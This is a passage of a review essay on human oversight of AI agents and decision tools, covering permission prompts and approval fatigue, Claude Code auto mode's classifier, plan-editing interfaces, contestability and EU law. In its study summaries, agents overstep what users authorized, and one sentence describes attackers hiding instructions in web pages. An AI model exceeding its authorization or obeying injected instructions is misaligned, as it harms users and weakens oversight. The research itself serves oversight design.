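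The decline looks like fatigue, but 50 harmless prompts in a row also give people some reason to expect another harmless one. About 83% of testers missed the command even early on, so neither fatigue nor growing trust explains most of the failure. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users.

Auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. This supports the view that approving every step does little to keep a person in control. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, and it doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in this experiment.

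Data on individual users over time would do more to separate trust from fatigue:

| What to look at | If trust is well founded | If users are tired |
|---|---|---|
| When they loosen the setting | After good results on similar tasks | After many prompts, whatever the results |
| Which actions they free | Those the agent gets right or they can easily undo | Those that prompt them most |
| What they do after a serious mistake | Tighten the setting for similar tasks | Leave it alone |

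Users' growing trust in an AI agent looks well founded in one result Anthropic has published. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these staff had unusual expertise, and the averages don't show whether they gave the agent more freedom on the particular tasks where it had improved.

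To test fatigue more directly, a company could randomly give some users fewer prompts about harmless actions, without changing the agent's reliability, and count how many in each group later turned off the checks. If fewer did so in the group with fewer prompts, then fatigue is part of why users turn off the checks. Gusto, a payroll company, gave its engineers auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing them towards bypassing the checks entirely, but it had no comparison group.

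Researchers could test whether experienced users supervise an agent they let run by having it make harmless, reversible mistakes in a test project and recording how many the users catch in time. Measuring how often users interrupt the agent isn't enough, because that doesn't count the mistakes nobody stopped.

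## Showing users what an AI agent plans and does

Users can stop an agent's mistake only if they notice it before the agent acts. Suppose the loan officer asks an agent to book a trip to Amsterdam for a training course that starts at ten on Thursday morning. The agent takes 50 steps to compare flights and hotels, fill in forms and pay. If each step independently has a 99% chance of going right, the chance that all 50 do is about 61%. When the agent finishes, she sees the message "Trip booked", which doesn't show that her flight lands at 9:40 or that the ticket is non-refundable, and the agent has already spent the money.

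An interface can give her five chances to step in:

1. Before the agent starts, it lists its plan. She changes "find the cheapest flight on Thursday morning" to "find a flight on Wednesday evening". The edit takes seconds, whereas the same correction after payment could cost her a second ticket.
2. While the agent works, a running account shows each site it visits and each form it fills in. She can pause it if it is searching the wrong week.
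3. Before the agent pays, it stops for her approval and shows the flight, the price and the cancellation terms.
4. When the agent finishes, a summary links each claim to evidence, such as the airline's confirmation page, so she can check the date without repeating the search.
5. If something is still wrong, an undo button reverses what it can. It can remove an entry from her calendar, but it can't make the airline refund her.

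### Planning together

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype with most of these parts. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps in plain language and doesn't start until the user has edited or accepted it. The user can then watch the agent's browser, pause the agent and take over. The developers labelled each type of action by whether it is reversible. The agent scrolls without asking but always asks before uploading a file. Clicking a button could do almost anything, so a language model decides whether the user needs to approve the click.

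An agent working alone completed 30.3% of 162 test questions that required web searches and work with files. With help from a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each question, it completed 51.9%. The simulated user was another language model, and it supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so not all of the gain came from steering the agent. The test shows that an agent can use good advice, but real users would also have to notice when the agent needs it.

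Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once, including ordering a pizza and comparing aquarium prices. Many edited the agent's plans, usually to add their own preferences. Some checked the results much more carefully than others. One person reviewed the code and every screenshot, while another noticed that the agent was taking prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. Several wanted to go back to a completed step, change it and rerun the task from there.

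Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) modelled Cocoa, a research assistant built into a document editor, on the notebooks that data scientists use to run a program one block at a time. The user assigns each step to herself or the agent, and can correct the output of any step and rerun the ones after it. An AI travel agent built this way could shortlist flights, let the loan officer pick one, and then find a hotel to match.

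Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chatbot, both running the same agent, on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3) and about equal to the chatbot in ease of use and usefulness. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in their plans. They spent 54% of the chatbot session just reading output, compared with 34% of the Cocoa session. The study didn't measure whether the research improved.

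In the lab study of Cocoa, most participants gave every step to the agent, partly to see what it could do. When seven of them used it for a week, they kept more steps for themselves, especially those involving strategy or writing. A short test may therefore underestimate how much control people want. The results also don't show how people would supervise an agent that spends their money, because a failed search for papers does no lasting harm.

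### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether an AI agent gets better results when users step in. The 248 participants supervised an agent based on GPT-3.5 on six simulated everyday tasks. Some could edit the plan, some could correct each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both, and some could do neither. The plans for three of the tasks were flawed. The table shows how often the agent got the right result.

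| Task | Original plan | No involvement | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |

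Involvement made no significant difference on average, but it did on three of the tasks. The plan put the currency task's two required transactions into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people did so. Those who could only correct actions had no way to add the missing step.

Editing the plan worsened results on the alarm task, because the plan was already correct and some people introduced errors. The plan for the Japan trip was also correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, which people could catch only by checking its actions.

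The flawed plans were neatly organized and covered most of what the task required. Among participants who couldn't edit them, 79% to 97% of each group trusted each flawed plan to produce the right outcome. That trust was seriously misplaced for the currency task, which always failed, but more reasonable for the credit card task, where the agent succeeded 78% of the time despite the flaw. One participant who could edit the plans mostly left them alone because "they looked fine".

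Involvement also increased people's workload and lowered their confidence, without making them better at judging which plans or results to trust. Newer models should make fewer of these errors. The experiment may also understate the value of editing, because participants were given tasks that weren't their own, each with a fixed right answer. Magentic-UI's users mostly edited plans to add preferences, which often only the user knows. The loan officer, for example, would rather arrive the evening before.

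### What people approve

The approval prompt is the last chance to prevent a mistake that the user can't undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of prompts, and the company later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic's paid testers also let through most of the planted dangerous commands.

Independent studies have found people more alert than that, though still unreliable. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

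The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the people who reviewed every action. On Yan's figures, about 60% of it got past the group with rules, compared with about 40% for the people who reviewed every action. The group with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and they then personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

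Even attentive users can't always make a good decision, because many permission prompts don't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt to run a program called "setup" looks routine whatever the program contains.

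Even an exact description of the next action can hide the danger. Suppose the loan officer tells the agent to send only her travel dates to the course organizer. The agent copies her passport details into a file called "itinerary". Ten steps later, it asks to send the organizer that file, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) compared four prompts for catching problems like this one. The most detailed prompt repeated the user's original restriction, stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending one, and linked that statement to the recorded actions behind it. Eighty volunteers, 20 for each prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

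| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Restriction and combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the advantage of stating the combined effect could be due to chance. With either prompt, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps.

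Real users see far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did, so they would probably be less watchful. At 100 prompts a day, the most detailed version would take them about 55 minutes, compared with 27 for the short description. The detailed version therefore makes more sense for a few consequential actions, such as paying for the flight, than for every click.

### What developers changed

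Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. In March 2026, it introduced auto mode, which leaves most approvals to a classifier, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps too.

In an early test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. An agent might similarly take "clear my Thursday" as permission to cancel a hospital appointment. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

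Anthropic reports that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. It presents this as evidence that auto mode is safer in real use. But it didn't assign users to a mode at random, so people who approve actions manually may be doing riskier work. The systems may also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower that mode's percentage. Because both figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't show how common harm is in either mode overall.

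Developers can also have the agent ask for approval less often when users can reverse the result. Auto mode lets the agent edit files in the user's project without consulting the classifier, because programmers can normally restore earlier versions from their version history. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, proposes that prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, so that users can focus on the irreversible ones.

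Bookings and emails have no version history, but a designer can often delay the irreversible step. The agent could save an email as a draft, or reserve a fare that the airline will hold until midnight. This gives the loan officer a few hours to cancel at no cost. She still has to notice the mistake in that time, so the summary needs evidence she can check quickly.

### When the agent doesn't follow its plan

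The main objection to readable plans is that the agent may not do what its plan describes. He et al. examined 717 cases in which the agent had a high-quality plan, and in 235 of them it still produced the wrong result, usually because it filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action. An attacker can also cause a mismatch by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads after the user has approved the plan. A user who watches the agent less closely because she has read the plan may then be worse off than one who never saw it.

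Defenders of these interfaces can reply that the other parts don't have to rely on the agent's own account. In Hossain and colleagues' design, separate software records each action and which files were used to make each new file. The warning about the itinerary would come from that record, even if the agent described the file as a list of dates. Anthropic's classifier likewise sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence what it approves.

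Hossain and colleagues tested their recording software without human reviewers, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it could also block actions, the share of harmful effects that one agent actually caused fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. A user would still get no warning about the violations it missed.

Limits on the consequences of an agent's actions work even when nobody detects the problem. If the loan officer gives the agent a payment card loaded with £300, the agent can't spend £3,000, whatever is in its plan or summary, but it can still buy a £200 ticket for the wrong day. *Let the Agent Do It?* makes a similar point about programming agents, which can stay within their permissions and still go beyond the task.

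A log of actions also can't show what the agent left out. In the currency task, an accurate log would have listed one successful transaction and no errors, and the user would have had to compare it with her request to notice that the second transaction was missing. A complete plan can help even if the agent doesn't follow it. If the plan includes "book the return flight" and the log contains no payment for one, the interface can alert her to the missing booking before she leaves for Amsterdam.

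## Design guidelines and the right to contest a decision

Designers who add AI to a product are more likely to consult published guidelines than to run their own experiments on overreliance. The guidelines condense such research into short instructions, and they mostly protect the person using the tool. When a loan officer uses an AI tool and refuses a loan, the applicant never sees the tool, and her protection depends on whether she can challenge the decision.

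### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, started with 168 recommendations from products, articles and research papers. They merged similar ones, dropped those that were too vague to design for (such as "build trust"), and tried out the rest on 13 products. Eight of the final 18 correspond to Horvitz's principles for mixed-initiative interaction. The guidelines cover four phases:

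- **At the start (2 guidelines):** make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.
- **During interaction (4):** act at a suitable moment, show relevant information, respect social norms and avoid reinforcing biases.
- **When the system is wrong (5):** make it easy to call up, dismiss and correct, do less when the user's goal is unclear, and explain why the system acted as it did.
- **Over time (7):** remember recent interactions, learn from the user, change cautiously, invite feedback, show how the user's actions will affect the system, offer overall controls and announce updates.

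A loan tool that followed the 18 guidelines would tell the officer how often its recommendations are wrong, let her correct a figure it misread and warn her when the bank installs a new model. These features give her more agency, but none of the guidelines requires that she form her own view before accepting the tool's, so a designer could follow them all and still build a tool whose recommendations she accepts without reading the file.

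Amershi and colleagues had 49 practitioners look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products, including email filters and route planners. The practitioners found 313 cases of a product following a guideline and 277 violations. They judged 89 cases neutral and the guideline inapplicable in 106. Products often failed to explain what they did, to show how reliable they were or to offer overall controls. One navigation app, for example, recommended the "best route" without giving its criteria.

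The test shows that practitioners can recognize the guidelines in real products. It is weaker evidence of how much each guideline matters, because the researchers asked people to look for examples and paid up to $20 extra for screenshots of them.

### Guidance for newer systems

Google's People + AI Guidebook resembles a course. It has chapters on topics such as users' needs, data collection and errors, along with case studies, a workshop kit and a glossary (Yildirim, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2023, *Investigating How Practitioners Use Human-AI Guidelines*). It therefore covers decisions a team makes long before anyone designs a screen.

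*Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (Weisz, He and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier guidelines suit systems that sort things into categories better than systems that write or draw. A generative tool can respond differently to the same request, and even its developers may not know everything it can do, which makes it hard to tell users what to expect. The IBM team proposes six principles with four strategies each. One strategy is to add friction that slows users down at key decision points, so that they don't rely too heavily on the tool.

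Eighteen practitioners at IBM looked for the principles in nine commercial applications, and two product teams then applied the principles in their own work. This again tested whether designers could use the advice. It did not test whether friction improves decisions, a question on which Buçinca and colleagues' results were mixed.

*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives 14 principles for agents from 106 research papers. Under these principles, users should be able to override an agent at any point. Consistency also ranks above accuracy, because people can learn to work around predictable mistakes but not random ones. For example, a loan officer can allow for a model that always undervalues seasonal businesses.

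| Guidance | Main subject | Advice on control | Advice on judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AI features in products | Let users dismiss, correct and customize the system | Show how reliable it is and explain its actions |
| Google | Developing AI products | A chapter on feedback and control | A chapter on explanations and trust |
| IBM | Generative AI | Let users edit outputs along with the AI | Slow users down at key decisions |
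| Zhu and colleagues | AI agents | Let users override the agent at any point | Preserve users' competence and avoid features that make them dependent |

Three evaluators rated nine products on Zhu and colleagues' principles, from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, at +1.14, and the companion chatbot Character.ai had the lowest, at −0.36. Across the products, the principle of preventing unhealthy dependency scored lowest, at −1.22.

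The evaluators spent about an hour and a half on each product, which is long enough to notice flattery or exaggerated claims but not to see anyone become dependent. The score is therefore a judgment about features that might cause dependency. The researchers also used these evaluations to reword the principles, so the ratings aren't an independent test of them.

### What the evidence leaves out

Evidence for a guideline may show that designers can apply it, that users prefer products that follow it, or that people make better decisions with those products. Amershi's and Weisz's teams collected evidence that designers can apply their guidelines.

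Li, Vorvoreanu and colleagues (2023) studied users' preferences in *Assessing Human-AI Interaction Early through Factorial Surveys*. They ran 18 surveys, one for each Microsoft guideline, with 1,300 crowd workers in total. Each survey described two versions of an invented product, only one of which followed the guideline. In one survey, the product was a slide program that could coach people on their speaking. One version listed speed, filler words and inappropriate language as the things it would comment on, while the other mentioned only improving their style.

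Participants rated each version on how in control they would feel, how much they would trust it and how useful it seemed, and then chose one. They only occasionally preferred the version that broke the guideline, mostly because of concerns about privacy and trust. Those who preferred the version that followed it often mentioned control, reliability or feeling productive.

Two of the surveys failed because the difference between the versions wasn't noticeable enough. One of them was about the guideline on making clear how well the system works, which is probably the most relevant of the 18 guidelines to overreliance. The other 16 surveys left 1,043 responses for analysis.

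Li and colleagues also told some participants that the product worked well "most of the time" and others that it did so only "sometimes". In most surveys, they found no sign that this changed the effect of following the guideline. If a guideline raises trust in an unreliable product as much as in a reliable one, it could make overreliance worse. The surveys can't show whether this happens, because participants read descriptions and never had to accept or reject advice.

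Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 31 practitioners (16 of them at Google) from 14 organisations about how they use such guidance. The practitioners used the guidebook to solve design problems, teach colleagues, write their own guidelines and win support for their ideas. They wanted more help with the earlier question of whether AI should solve the problem they had chosen at all. The researchers did not assess whether the guidebook had improved any products.

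None of these studies provides evidence that people make better decisions. Other studies have tested some of the individual recommendations, such as giving explanations, with mixed results. To test a whole set of guidelines, a bank could redesign the loan tool to follow them, give the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers, and compare overreliance and underreliance in the two groups.

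### Protecting the person decided about

Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it reviewed. A button that lets a loan officer dismiss a recommendation doesn't give the applicant this ability. According to *Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024), most frameworks for responsible AI don't explicitly include contestability, and those that cover it tend to do so under transparency or fairness.

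People also disagree about what contestability involves. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) analysed responses to a discussion paper on an AI ethics framework for Australia. Most treated contestability as an appeal after the decision, much like an appeal against a human decision. Kars Alfrink and colleagues take a broader view. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) quotes their definition of contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", which means people can also dispute how an organisation builds and uses a system.

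Alfrink and colleagues' framework has five system features: built-in safeguards, interactive control over decisions, explanations, requests for human review, and tools that let affected people and outsiders scrutinize the system. Six development practices, including quality checks before and after launch, support those features. But according to *Contestable Camera Cars*, nobody has validated the framework, and it lacks the guidance and examples practitioners would need to apply it readily.

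Consider a woman who earns €1,200 a month and applies for a housing benefit with an income limit of €1,500. In March, her employer also paid her €900 in back pay. The agency's software takes March as a typical month, puts her income at €2,100 and refuses the benefit. Spread over a year, the back pay adds only €75 a month, so she should qualify. To put this right, she and the agency have to get through five steps:

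1. **Notice.** The agency tells her about the refusal, that software played a part in it and how long she has to respond. If the letter just says "application closed", she may not realize there is anything to challenge.
2. **Reasons.** The letter gives the €2,100 figure and shows that it came from her March pay. "Income too high" would be accurate but would give her no way to find the mistake.
3. **Challenge.** She sends her payslips and explains the back pay. She needs to be able to do this without a lawyer, and by phone or on paper if she can't use the website.
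4. **Human review.** A caseworker checks the payslips and has the authority to reverse the refusal. If he sees only the software's conclusion, he may repeat its mistake, just as the loan officer can by accepting "decline".
5. **Correction.** The agency pays the benefit from the date it was due. It also changes how the software treats one-off payments and looks for other people it refused for the same reason.

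An appeal process can easily fix an error for the people who appeal and leave it in place for everyone else. If an agency's software wrongly refuses a benefit to 1,000 people and 100 of them appeal, a perfect review process still leaves 900 without it. Most of them may never learn that the decision was wrong. The agency could find them by checking its records, and it could have prevented the error by testing the software on people with irregular pay.

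The reasons may also need to go beyond the individual case. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that people need to know why an organisation built and deployed a system as it did. Knowing this, the woman could object to the agency's figure for her and also to its use of a single month's pay. But she would have more to read, and most claimants probably just want the benefit.

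### What makes a decision seem fair

Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2021), in *Fair and Responsible AI*, argue that the design of the process for challenging a decision affects whether people consider the decision fair and are satisfied with it. In a 2023 experiment, Mireia Yurrita and colleagues had 267 people judge the fairness of loan decisions. The descriptions of the decisions varied in whether applicants got an explanation, whether a human oversaw the system and whether applicants could contest the outcome.

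*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) found that explanations made people rate the information they received as fairer, and that the ability to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer. It found no evidence that human oversight made the procedure seem fairer, which it takes as a challenge to common assumptions about human involvement. An applicant may reasonably care more about being able to point out a mistake herself than about oversight by an official she never sees.

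The experiment measured how fair a described process seemed, so it doesn't show that oversight is useless. The ratings would not reflect errors that a reviewer quietly corrected, and an appeal process that looked open but never changed a decision might still score well. An agency should therefore also track how many wrong refusals it finds and reverses.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, when the person explicitly consents, or when EU or national law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the organization must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. In the third, the law that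 authorizes the decision must provide suitable safeguards, so the rights of someone refused housing benefit by an automated system may depend on the country they live in.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply if a caseworker makes a real decision with the software's help. But on Züger and colleagues' reading of the Schufa ruling, a caseworker who merely approves the software's output hasn't made such a decision.

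The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to assess people for public benefits, credit or jobs. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. These requirements cover what the design makes possible, but it is harder to regulate whether overseers exercise judgment or merely follow procedure.

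Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must clearly describe the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if a human made the final decision. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a review, so she would need another law, such as her country's rules on appealing against official decisions, to get the decision reversed.

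The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including Article 14. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, but it applies only to high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

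Like Article 22, California's 2026 law against firing decisions made by AI alone depends heavily on what counts as a human decision. A manager who checks a worker's record and hears her side before dismissing her has clearly made one, but it is less clear that a manager has if he approves 50 dismissals from a ranked list in ten minutes.

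## The case for effortless help

Nearly all the designs described so far require extra time or effort from users. Few people would object when the stakes are high, as when a manager spends days giving 50 workers a proper hearing before dismissing them, since the workers could lose their livelihoods. But people use AI tools mostly for smaller matters. Opponents of these designs argue that a tool should take work away, and that a designer who adds some back has to show that the benefit to the user justifies it. This view is common. According to Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, frictionless design has long dominated both AI and applied behavioural science.

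### Attention is scarce

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead gave the classic version of the argument in 1911. He thought it a mistake to tell people to think about what they are doing, because civilization advances as people learn to do more without thinking. He compared thought to "cavalry charges in a battle", which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments.

In *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher defends AI help on the grounds that effort spent on trivial matters leaves less for important ones, so an assistant that handles the trivial ones frees its user to think about the rest. Danaher himself had tried and failed several times to keep a household budget. Then his bank began sorting his spending automatically and suggesting savings. He now keeps less track of his spending in his head but saves more each month.

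Danaher adds that people who are short of money or time may gain most from effortless help. He cites research by Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir which found that scarcity takes up people's attention, leaving less for everything else. A compulsory 30-second pause is hardest on people with little time, such as someone filling in a form between two shifts.

The writer Nicholas Carr objects that people who hand over small mental tasks may lose the capacity for large ones. He relies partly on an experiment in which people solved a river-crossing puzzle on a computer. People whose software showed the permitted moves were faster at first, but those without prompts later solved the puzzle more efficiently and, eight months afterwards, remembered better how to solve it.

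Danaher accepts that skills fade without use but argues that the loss matters only if the skill is important. He would avoid AI help when a task is valuable in itself, the loss of ability is likely to be widespread, and the practical benefits are slight. He also thinks independent ability is useful mainly if the tools break down, which is rare.

That works for a household budget but less well for the loan officer, because a loan model can be wrong while running normally, and she needs to understand lending to notice the error. Danaher limits his argument to personal uses of AI, so it doesn't extend to her work.

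### The freedom to delegate

Many people would rather not decide some things for themselves. They may lack expertise, dread regretting the choice or want to spend the time on something else. *Requiring choice is a form of paternalism* (Sunstein, 2017) argues that an institution treats these people paternalistically if it makes them decide anyway because it believes choosing is good for them. John Stuart Mill held that individuals usually know their own interests better than officials do. Sunstein argues that, if so, they should also know when to leave a choice to somebody else. On this argument, an interface meant to protect a person's agency can override it by making her form her own view before it helps her.

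Sunstein concedes that people may delegate for bad reasons. The effort of choosing comes now and the benefits come later, so a student may ask for the answer tonight and regret it in the exam. Opponents of paternalism would usually tell her what she stands to lose and leave the decision to her. Sunstein also suggests that, because people tend to be overconfident, those who admit they would rather not choose may be unusually likely to be right. He sees considerable appeal in asking people to choose but letting them take a default instead. An AI tool could do this with a prompt that has a skip button.

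A designer who imposes one kind of friction on everybody will also misjudge some people. Some of the designers Kocaballi and colleagues studied called it "liberating", while others felt it only slowed them down. According to *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), designing or buying an AI product to help people without understanding their goals and values is an example of unjustified paternalism. A compulsory pause can fit that description, and so can a chatbot that writes the whole essay for a student who wanted to learn how.

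The paternalism objection is much weaker when the decision affects someone else. A bank that makes its loan officer check a bakery's file does so mainly to protect the bakery's owner and the bank's money, not the officer herself. An adult may let an app pick her film, but she has less right to let it pick who gets a loan. For decisions like the loan officer's, whether the check works matters more than whether it is paternalistic.

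### When extra thinking pays

In an earlier article, *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014), Sunstein argues that whether to require a choice depends largely on the burden of making decisions and the harm from errors. Suppose a forced check has the following effects on the loan officer. The figures are invented for illustration.

| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she accepts | 95% | 92% |
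| Wrong recommendations she corrects | 20% | 40% |
| Her accuracy if the AI is right 75% of the time | 76.3% | 79.0% |
| Her accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time | 87.5% | 86.8% |

The check doubles the number of mistakes she catches, but with the better AI it makes her less accurate, because there are fewer mistakes to catch and more good advice for her to reject. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, the check adds 0.20 × (1 − *p*) to her accuracy through the extra mistakes she catches and subtracts 0.03 × *p* through the good advice she rejects. The gain is larger until *p* reaches 0.20 ÷ 0.23, or about 87%, and above that the check makes her decisions worse.

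So far we have assumed that the check takes no time. Suppose it takes a minute, and the bank would spend up to 50 minutes of the officer's time to avoid one mistake. Checking is then worthwhile only if it avoids at least one mistake per 50 files, a gain of two percentage points in accuracy, which lowers the break-even point to 78%. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, the officer would spend 40 minutes checking 40 files and get about one more of them right.

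Mistakes also differ in cost. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank three times as much as turning away a good customer. When the AI recommends "approve", following it wrongly produces a bad loan, while rejecting it wrongly only loses a customer. When it recommends "decline", the costs are the other way round. If she responds to both kinds of recommendation at the rates in the first table, the check pays when the AI is right less often than this:

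| | Check takes no time | Check takes a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes cost the same | 87% | 78% |
| AI recommends "approve" | 95% | 92% |
| AI recommends "decline" | 69% | 62% |

(In the last two rows, turning away a good customer costs as much as 50 minutes of her time.)

If 90% of recommendations to approve and 90% of recommendations to refuse are right, the bank should require a check on approvals but not on refusals. The bakery's owner would disagree, because a wrong refusal costs him far more than it costs the bank. Whether to check refusals too depends on whose costs should count, and the arithmetic can't determine that.

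It also assumes the officer's skill stays the same. If a year of effortless help halves the share of wrong recommendations she corrects, from 20% to 10%, her accuracy with the better AI falls from 87.5% to 86.5%. That is slightly below the 86.8% she would get with the check, if the check still works after a year and she hasn't learned to click through it.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how likely the AI is to be right about the file on the screen. At best, the bank knows how often the AI was right about past files. A model that is right 90% of the time overall might be right only 60% of the time about seasonal businesses, and for those businesses the check would add about six percentage points.

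### Ways of consulting an AI

An average can also hide a rare mistake that outweighs many small gains. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) give the example of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In September 2023, a study on Cruise's own blog reported that its taxis caused 94% fewer accidents than comparable taxis with human drivers. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked them into a Cruise taxi. The taxi stopped, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet as it pulled over. This one accident barely changed the averages, but California withdrew Cruise's licence, and about a year later General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

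Lehner and Yeo's main example is a hospital whose doctors use AI to look for cancer in medical images. In their invented figures, 200 of every 1,000 patients have cancer. Doctors find 145 of these cancers without the AI and 160 with it. The AI helps them find 25 they would have missed, but leads them to miss 10 they would have found.

If the hospital counts only the results, the AI raises the value of each case from 0.18 to 0.40 on the paper's scale. But when a doctor misses a cancer, someone usually investigates, and the hospital takes the blame for relying on AI in 80% of the ten misses per 1,000 patients. Hardly anybody investigates a correct diagnosis to see whether the AI helped. With a penalty of 30 for each miss traced to the AI, the misses subtract 10 × 0.8 × 30 = 240 points per 1,000 patients, or 0.24 per patient. After some smaller adjustments, the value with AI is 0.15, which is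 lower than the 0.18 without it, so the hospital would do better to refuse the AI even though it helps patients.

Lehner and Yeo then simulated several ways of using an AI slightly more accurate than the doctor.

| What the doctor does | Cases she works on | Results for patients | Value to the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every AI reading | None | Better than without AI | Negative |
| Accepts confident readings and decides the rest alone | About 35% | Up to 90% more improvement than from accepting everything | Negative, especially if she and the AI often disagree |
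| Accepts only confident readings of "cancer" and decides the rest alone | All the rest | Up to 61% more improvement than from accepting everything | Positive |
| Does the same, but considers the AI's advice and explanation for the rest | All the rest | Better still | Lower, and possibly negative |
| Decides first and consults the AI only when unsure | All | Better than without AI | Positive, if the penalty is halved |

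The table gives some support to the case for effortless help. Patients do better even when the doctor accepts everything the AI suggests, and better still when she works on only a third of the cases. Asking her to weigh explanations helps patients, but it can hurt the hospital because the AI sometimes persuades her to accept a wrong reading. Deciding every case first gives her more work, which the simulation doesn't account for.

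The results depend heavily on the penalty of 30, which is mostly a penalty for appearing to defer to a machine. Lehner and Yeo point out that requiring doctors to make every final decision can increase that penalty and so keep a beneficial tool from patients. They suggest making doctors responsible for a sound process instead, whether or not they make the final decision. A hospital that mainly fears blame could also add a check that does little except make the doctor look responsible.

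### Oversight that provides cover

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that governments already do something similar. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some let officials overrule the algorithm, and others require "meaningful" oversight without defining it. He concludes that people can't reliably provide any of the protection these policies promise.

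Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. The judges were exercising discretion, but their overrides often made outcomes worse. Forced checks can also fail. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

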